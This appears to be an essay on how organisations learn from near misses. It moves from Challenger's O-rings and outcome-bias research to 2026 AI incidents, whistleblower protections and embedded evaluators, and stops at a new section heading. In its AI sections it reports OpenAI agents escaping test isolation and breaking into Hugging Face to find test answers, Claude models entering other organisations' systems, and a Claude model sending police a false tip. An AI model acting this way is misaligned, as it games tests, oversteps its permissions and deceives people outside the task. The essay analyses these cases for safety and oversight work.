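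On the second space shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned about a third of the way to the centre of one of the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints. The gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but the shuttle returned safely. In tests, a ring failed only when engineers cut it all the way to the centre, so NASA officials later spoke of a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the Challenger accident, thought this made no sense. He argued that if a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under a load it should bear easily, the bridge has no safety margin, because the beam shouldn't have cracked at all.

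More flights came back with damaged rings in 1984 and 1985. After the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, engineers found that soot had blown past a first ring. That April, gas burned through a first ring in another joint and damaged the backup. NASA then made the problem a formal bar to launching, but waived it before every later flight. Engineers kept making small repairs, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the risk as acceptable, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

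On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers expected the rings to be about 20°F colder than on any earlier flight. Cold rubber is stiffer and seals more slowly. In a conference call, the company advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected that rings had also been damaged on a flight at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter. The engineers' charts had left out the flights without damage, which would have made the pattern much clearer. Joints like the one that failed had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

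Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the call. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers then approved the launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. It also found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know the engineers still opposed the launch. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

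### Normalization of deviance

After about ten years of research, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that people at NASA and Thiokol had come to accept departures from their own standards as normal, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". They had analysed the damage after each flight and sincerely believed that it was safe to fly. Vaughan rejected the widespread view that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", a comparison Feynman had made.

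Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that the threat of punishment would not have prevented the accident, because people who think they are following the rules don't expect to be punished.

Others put more blame on individuals. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, the Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the launch approval, and in his 2009 memoir he also holds particular managers responsible for going ahead with the launch.

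Vaughan's account explains the years of flights with damaged O-rings better than it explains the evening before Challenger's launch. Several engineers objected strongly that evening to launching in conditions outside their experience, so they, at least, had not accepted the cold as normal. The concept of normalisation of deviance is also easier to apply after an accident than before one. Every complex organisation tolerates some irregularities, most of them harmless, and the concept doesn't identify which ones will cause fatal accidents.

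### Experiments on near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager who had escaped failure by luck about as highly as the one who had succeeded, and more favourably than the one who had failed.

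In further studies, people who learned of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who had no such information. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that those who learned of the near miss felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Their choice could have been reasonable if the near miss had taught them that failure was less likely.

The manager's judgement fits a broader pattern called outcome bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, told 692 people about a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated a doctor's decision to operate at 1.81 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed, although the doctor knew the same facts in both cases. Even people who said the outcome shouldn't count showed the bias.

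Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Emphasising how close the disaster came removes this false reassurance but may do nothing more. According to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, people who hear that only luck prevented an accident are about as likely to take precautions as people who never heard about the near miss.

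These effects may not apply to everyone who has a near miss. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reviews earlier studies of farmers, some of which found that farmers became more cautious after a near miss and others that they became less cautious. A manager usually reads about a near miss in a report, without feeling the danger as a farmer does when a sleeve catches in a machine.

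### What one lucky escape should change

Suppose a rocket design is either sound, with a 1% chance of disaster on each flight, or flawed, with a 10% chance, and that the two seem equally likely. The risk on the next flight is then 5.5%. After one safe return, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the design is flawed as

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99), or about 48%.

The estimated risk falls only to 5.3%, because even a flawed rocket usually returns.

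This calculation ignores the condition of the rocket. Suppose a flawed design comes back damaged on 40% of flights and undamaged on 50%, while a sound one comes back damaged on 9% and undamaged on 90%. The same safe return can then be good or bad news:

| What people learn | Chance if flawed | Chance if sound | New probability of a flaw | New risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It returned, and nobody inspected it | 90% | 99% | 48% | 5.3% |
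| It returned undamaged | 50% | 90% | 36% | 4.2% |
| It returned damaged | 40% | 9% | 82% | 8.3% |

Before Challenger's last launch, shuttles had flown safely 24 times, but seven of those flights had damage in the kind of joint that later failed. In an illustrative calculation with invented numbers, counting only the safe returns puts the risk at 1.8%, while also counting the damage puts it at 6.5%, higher than the estimate before the first flight.

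Whether damage is alarming depends on how often a sound design would suffer it. If engineers had predicted that good joints would burn on a third of flights, burns at that rate would not have been alarming. NASA's engineers expected no burns, and changed their view of what was normal after they saw them. Anyone who revises their expectations this way every time will never learn from damage, because they will always conclude that a sound design would have produced it too.

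### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models ran as agents, which work through tasks by themselves, and most were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. They found ways to get both, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

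Staff had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it, the tests resumed, and within days agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

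Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. It made the connection the next day and disclosed it on 21 July, about ten days after the break-in began.

As with the O-rings, people repaired the visible fault and carried on. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the significance of the agents' messages, which other staff had seen in May. If so, they hadn't come to accept this behaviour as normal, because they didn't know about it.

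OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered these tests. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

Under another new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as Boisjoly thought NASA should have done.

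### Anthropic's reports

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, but the search missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found that one in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

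Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers milder behaviour, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting round restrictions on data. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder, and the model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out submitting forms.

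Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face's systems | From about 11 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
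| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters another organisation's systems | January | August | 9 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude's tip did no harm because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's safeguards played no part.

After the summer incidents, Anthropic introduced a program that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a human, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In October it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also began changing how it trains its models.

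### Warning or minor incident

Amodei argues that every frontier AI company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, though he admits the incident is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and happened at one company. He thinks more capable agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of them could take over huge numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

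The case for calling these events minor is strongest for Anthropic's own incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* stresses that no model decided to break out. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this false. Anthropic adds that Claude kept to its assigned exercises, never hid what it had done and sometimes tried to stop. It considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and the October cases much less severe than the earlier ones. Anthropic has an obvious interest in judging its own incidents as minor, but it published many of the facts that outsiders need to dispute that judgment.

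One test weakens the excuse that Claude thought nothing was real. When Anthropic edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that it was more likely to cause real harm and still attacked.

Small damage is reassuring only if whatever kept it small will last. If OpenAI's agents did little harm because they were only trying to get answers to a test, more capable agents with the same aim might do little harm too. But if the agents did little harm because they couldn't do more, that protection will disappear as models improve. The evidence is mixed. Most of the activity served the test, but some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access that might be useful to the group. AI companies also replace their models every few months, whereas the shuttle's design changed little between flights, so a good safety record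 is weaker evidence about the next model than it was about the next flight.

None of this establishes Amodei's timetable, because the incident alone can't support a forecast about capabilities. His advice is still sound where following it takes little effort. Any company can search its own records for similar behaviour, and in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident both Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had hacked real systems. Whether to stop training as well is a separate decision, and stopping would be much more expensive. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that by 1 September OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed or paused some of their work, but neither was stopping.

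### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a pre-mortem, an exercise devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then reads them out in turn, and the team uses the list to improve the plan. People find it easier to voice doubts because the leader has asked for them. A company about to test a model could imagine that the model has reached a real website and harmed someone, and ask how it happened.

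The evidence for pre-mortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. In *Meltdown*, Fisk repeats a common claim that a 1989 study showed they help people identify reasons for an outcome. That study, by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, found that people give more reasons for an event when they treat it as certain. But it didn't test pre-mortems on real plans, and more reasons aren't necessarily better ones. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 people evaluated a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. That is useful if people were overconfident, but the experiment didn't show that pre-mortems made their plans work better.

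A pre-mortem takes less than an hour, so even a small benefit would justify it. A team could also use the method after a near miss, by imagining that the incident had ended badly and asking what prevented that outcome. If it was something outside the team's control, such as a stranger's spam filter, the team still has a problem to fix.

### Reporting near misses

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread an ambiguous instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

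The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

Flying has become far safer since then, but better aircraft, training and warning devices also contributed, and nobody has isolated the effect of the reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is. The best evidence that reporting helps comes from cases like the one in 1974, where warning others about a known danger would probably have saved lives. *The Technology Almost Always Fails Last*, by tyweeks, describes a similar case in nuclear power, where a valve failed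 at the Davis-Besse plant 18 months before a nearly identical failure at Three Mile Island, but operators had no system for sharing the lesson.

AI companies could benefit in the same way. All four Claude incidents that Anthropic described in September happened in tests built by one outside partner, so any other company using those tests would want to know quickly. But reporting a problem may expose a company to legal trouble. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Regulators could follow the aviation model and reduce penalties for companies that report promptly, while still punishing concealment. They would have less reason to protect companies from paying for harm to others, because a company's decision to run a dangerous test is different from a pilot's honest mistake.

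Reporting also depends on what managers seem to want. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports Peter Madsen's finding that NASA recorded near misses better when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of a project. Reporting was low when the shuttle Columbia launched in 2003. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing disaster, but on this one it fatally damaged a wing.

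### Independent investigation

An organisation that investigates itself may fix the immediate fault and miss the wider problem, as OpenAI did in early July. The American nuclear regulator sends its own inspection team to a reactor when a fault raises the risk of core damage enough, even if no radioactive material has been released, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*.

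AI has no equivalent system, though outsiders have begun to do some of this work. METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published a report on the same day as the company's own. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's and a role in reporting incidents. These arrangements depend on the companies' consent, which a company could withdraw if an investigation became embarrassing. A regulator would avoid this problem if it had the power to demand records after any serious near miss and staff who could understand them.

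Investigating an accident doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from it. The Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident exposed the history of the O-rings in detail, yet NASA again grew used to damage that earlier crews had survived, and lost Columbia 17 years after Challenger.

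## Why bad news fails to reach the people who decide

While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit in January 2003, engineers who had seen film of foam hitting it during launch asked for photographs of the wing. Managers turned them down. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to colleagues but never sent it. He later said he hadn't wanted to go over his superiors' heads.

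AI companies also have layers of management, so a chief executive may learn of a worrying test result only from a summary of a summary.

### How a warning fades on the way up

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser arranged for students to take a telephone message for another participant, who was about to arrive. Students were less likely to pass on the whole message when the news was bad than when it was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum" about undesirable messages. The students hadn't caused the bad news and had no job to lose, so discomfort alone seems enough to produce the effect.

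Fear can keep employees from telling their bosses about problems. In a theoretical paper published in 2000, the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described "organisational silence", in which most people in an organisation know about a problem and nobody tells the leaders. They traced it to managers who dislike criticism and believe that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. When Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason they gave was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer.

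People who do speak up often soften the message, and small changes accumulate. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 40% chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw, and the chief executive would delay the release for anything above 20%. Four managers stand between them, and each lowers the figure they receive by a quarter, perhaps because the test was artificial or a fix is on its way. The chief executive is told the chance is about 13% and doesn't delay the release.

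| | Engineer | First manager | Second manager | Third manager | Fourth manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw passed on | 40% | 30% | 22.5% | 16.9% | 12.7% |

If each manager also has a 20% chance of not passing the warning on at all, it reaches the chief executive only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). So the chief executive will probably hear nothing, and will otherwise hear a figure too low to act on, even though no single manager did anything drastic.

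For a chief executive in this position, silence is only weak evidence that a model has no such flaw. If one model in ten has such a flaw and engineers always notice it, hearing nothing lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 6%.

Managers have to filter some of what they hear, since no executive could read every engineer's doubts. This becomes a problem when they hold back news because it is unwelcome. In an organisation that campaigns against AI, the unwelcome news may be a reassuring test result.

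### Bénabou's model of shared denial

Managers may also soften a warning because they have persuaded themselves not to believe it. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, built a mathematical model of how such denial spreads through an organisation. In the model, people feel hope or dread in advance (anticipatory utility), and their futures depend on one another.

A group works on a joint project. Each person i either puts in effort (eⁱ = 1), at a cost c, or doesn't (eⁱ = 0). The project eventually gives that person

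θ[αeⁱ + (1 − α)e⁻ⁱ],

where e⁻ⁱ is the average effort of everyone else and θ is how valuable the project turns out to be. The term 1 − α measures how much a person's fortunes depend on colleagues. Before anyone chooses, they all see the same signal. With probability q it is good news and θ equals θ_H. Otherwise it is bad news and θ equals θ_L, which is lower. Someone who sees bad news can face it and stop working, or suppress it and carry on in hope. The weight a person gives to hope and dread is s.

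If θ_L is positive, the group still benefits when people carry on after bad news, as a losing sports team does. Colleagues' misplaced optimism then improves the situation, which makes the truth easier to face and limits the spread of denial. If θ_L is negative, carrying on does damage, as when a bank keeps buying bad loans. The same could be true of a company that keeps training a dangerous model. The truth is then harder to face because it includes the harm that colleagues in denial are about to do. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

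We can see when denial can sustain itself by comparing how much hope a person gains from suppressing bad news in two groups. In a group of realists, someone who faces the news expects a payoff of 0, because everybody stops. Someone who suppresses it expects θ_H, so the gain is θ_H.

In a group of deniers, someone who faces the news expects (1 − α)θ_L, the harm from colleagues who carry on. Someone who joins them can't be fully confident, because habitual deniers know they would remember good news whichever signal had arrived. They fall back on the original odds and expect qθ_H + (1 − q)θ_L. The gain from denial is larger among deniers than among realists when

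(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L).

The left side of the inequality is how much hope deniers lose because they can't fully trust their own good news. The right side is how much harm from colleagues they avoid thinking about. The downside of denial is the same in both groups, so when the inequality holds, some people will face bad news if their colleagues are realists but suppress it if their colleagues are deniers.

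For example, let θ_H = 10, θ_L = −20, q = 0.8, α = 0.2 and c = 0.5. The left side is 6 and the right side is 16. A person who suppresses the news gains 10 units of hope among realists and 20 among deniers. In either group they lose 4.5, with 0.5 from wasted effort and 4 from what their own work adds to their losses. These figures leave out discounting and the mental effort of self-deception. With s = 0.3, the hope is worth 3 among realists, which is less than the 4.5 lost, and 6 among deniers, which is more, so denial is worthwhile only among deniers.

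Workers may lose their jobs if their managers are wrong about a project, but managers lose little when a worker puts too much effort into a doomed one. Workers therefore have a strong reason to ignore bad news when their managers do, while managers have little reason to copy their workers. In the model, a manager's realism spreads to workers in the same way.

Bénabou proves that denial could spread like this among otherwise rational people, but he doesn't show that it does. When he wrote, there was no formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm, so he relied on case histories and official investigations. His model also assumes that people who accept the bad news stop working, whereas many in AI companies accept it and stay. Hubinger, for example, puts the chance of extinction above 10% and still works at Anthropic.

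### What the model predicts for staff who own shares

Owning company shares ties an employee's wealth to colleagues' decisions, which raises 1 − α. In the model, this makes collective denial more likely, especially when people can't easily sell or leave. Bénabou notes that Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock. Most never moved this money, though they could have done so at almost any point before the company collapsed. Inertia or ignorance could also explain why they kept the stock.

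Better evidence comes from a study by Cheng and colleagues that Bénabou cites. Around the peak of the US housing boom, managers who packaged mortgages for investors were more likely to buy a house than were property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They were risking their own money, so they probably believed what they told customers.

In Bénabou's model, how much shares encourage AI company employees to deny bad news depends on what the news is. An employee with shares has more to lose than an outsider if an AI system causes lawsuits or ruins the company. But extinction would kill them both, so shares add almost nothing to the employee's loss. The model does allow for a whole society to be in denial about extinction, and Bénabou mentions global warming as a problem that ties everyone's fate together. Shares also give employees a simpler motive to play down danger, because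 a slowdown could cost them money.

A test could ask employees to predict the results of safety evaluations on unreleased models and pay them for accuracy. Researchers could compare people who joined just before and just after a change in the pay scheme. Simply comparing large and small shareholders could mislead, because optimists may be keener to take shares as pay. If the model is right, large shareholders will be too optimistic mainly where their colleagues and managers dismiss bad news, and an employee who moves to a more realistic manager will start to predict better. If only the number of shares matters, ordinary self-interest is enough to explain the optimism. The prediction fails if shares make no difference, just as larger losses made no clear difference in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments on wishful thinking.

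### From OpenAI's exit terms to whistleblower laws

Some staff are already convinced there is a problem and only need protection when they report it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises an essay in which even Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warns that leaders of AI companies will be tempted to play down risks and hide warning signs.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress, had refused. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity, though Vox then reported that he had signed company documents that gave OpenAI this power. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former staff from most of these promises.

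The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to allow criticism about risk, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish anyone who went public after other routes had failed. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

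Legislators have since addressed part of the gap:

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US Congress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection for AI Act reports since August 2026 | Bill introduced in May 2025 |
| Whom it protects | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
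| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people in the company | The company or public authorities, and the public in some cases | Regulators, Congress, or people in the company |

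SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It protects employees who report such risks even when no law has been broken, as proposed in the 2024 letter, but only a small group of employees qualify. An engineer who makes models run faster and happens to discover a danger may not, although an older California law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law. SB 53 also doesn't protect a public post like Coxon's. The European rules cover far more people and sometimes protect public disclosure, but they may be of little use to someone employed in San Francisco.

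California's attorney general doesn't have to publish anonymised summaries of the reports until 2027, so there is no official count yet of people who have used the law. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel in November 2025, but people who used it had to wait until August 2026 for protection under the AI Act.

SB 53's rules on internal reporting are less noticed than its right to contact officials, but may matter more. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, send whoever made the report monthly updates, and inform the company's officers and directors every quarter. In the earlier example, a warning had a 41% chance of getting past four managers. Adding an independent second route that works 80% of the time would raise the warning's chance of reaching the top to 88%. In practice the two routes wouldn't be fully independent, because an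 employee too frightened to tell a manager may also distrust the anonymous channel.

Bénabou's model gives a reason to create these protections early. Before any news arrives, people would agree to protect whoever contradicts a hopeful view, but once they have committed themselves to that view, they may all want to silence that person. With the protections in place, they would have less reason to deny bad news, since it would probably come up again. They could also enjoy good news more, because a group known to suppress warnings can never be sure that an absence of warnings means things are going well.

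### Psychological safety and sincere dissent

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, found more drug errors in better-run hospital units, though she had expected fewer. Nurses there probably felt able to report mistakes, so more came to light. She later studied psychological safety, a shared belief that people can admit errors or ask awkward questions without being humiliated. Among 51 teams at a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety discussed their mistakes and sought feedback more, and they tended to perform better.

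This is a correlation, and success may also make a team feel safe. Psychological safety concerns only whether people speak up, and managers can still overrule them, as Thiokol's did when engineers objected openly the evening before Challenger's launch.

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with real disagreement in a 2001 experiment. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with an appointed devil's advocate, even when the group knew that the advocate believed what they were arguing. Nemeth thinks sincere dissenters stimulate others because they show courage and can't be expected to drop the argument when the exercise ends.

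These were small groups of students with little at stake. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged advice, so an appointed critic seems better than none. But it makes sense to look for a real opponent first. Before releasing a model, an AI company's leaders could hear directly from the tester who is most worried about it, rather than through a manager's summary. A group that campaigns for a pause could invite someone who has studied the evidence and thinks the risk is tiny.

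### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders don't depend on a manager for promotion, so they may find it easier to deliver bad news. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. He wanted them to examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products, and he compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access during development matters. Evaluators often used to see a model only shortly before its public release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier. The risk can also depend on flaws in the company's procedures that a test of the model won't reveal, such as gaps in monitoring. Apollo stands to benefit from the idea because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI's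 own account of the incident supports its argument.

Anthropic acted on the promise quickly. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, said that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and was in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators moved into Anthropic and that the company gave up any veto over what they publish. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the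 company can still make them remove certain sensitive findings.

The terms have varied across METR's recent publications. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic for its September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also worked under the older terms when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR had far more access for its study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, although that study began in August, before the promise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort on that study at about two and a half full-time staff.

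| Published | What METR could examine | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could edit it | METR approved the final version |
| 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it | No redactions and only minor changes |
| 5 November | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

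So the public saw the least of METR's evidence when METR had the deepest access. That is partly inevitable, because an evaluator with more access sees more secrets. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR was free to disclose that material had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it.

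METR still brought out some unwelcome facts. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less firm. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public version was accurate on its face, but it left out an important doubt, much as happens when a warning passes through several managers.

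METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Whether evaluators will come to depend on their host

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme backed by a foundation whose main donors have invested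 in Anthropic. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't shut out its regulator. Gyges considers the social ties the most serious problem.

Gyges also calls the comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie, without giving evidence of malice, and admits to being unable to prove that anyone intended the RAND money for METR. But the conflicts of interest don't depend on anyone's bad faith. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally, and a team that uses its offices, equipment and models is at least somewhat dependent. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may have more to lose than METR from finding that a model is unsafe.

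Working for the government isn't complete protection either. In 2009 David Beim, of Columbia Business School, examined why the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had not foreseen the financial crisis. The Fed's supervisors had legal powers that METR lacks, but staff told him that the supervisors deferred too much to the banks they oversaw, and that people inside the Fed were afraid to speak up.

In its November publications, METR contradicted Anthropic's public wording and made clear how much the company had removed, which is evidence that METR hasn't been captured so far. But those findings didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. A harder test will come if evaluators think a model is too dangerous to release and the company disagrees.

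Cotra (2026), who works at METR, proposes a partial remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Evaluators would publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists could judge whether they had investigated properly. This would make it harder for companies to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. The November redactions show how much publication depends on the company's consent.

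Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator has better experimental support. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution.

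A judgement about AI risk is harder to recheck than a pollution reading from a chimney, and few organisations have the skills to join a list of randomly assigned evaluators. A central fund would be easier to copy. AI companies could pay into it under rules set by a government, which would choose the evaluators and guarantee their access. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

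## Deciding in advance what will trigger action

When bad news reaches a company's leaders, they still have to decide what to do, often with a release date close and rivals about to launch. They could instead decide earlier, by promising to take a stated action if a stated condition arises. AI companies have made such promises since 2023. Psychologists have tested a similar technique on individuals for decades.

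### If-then plans for one person

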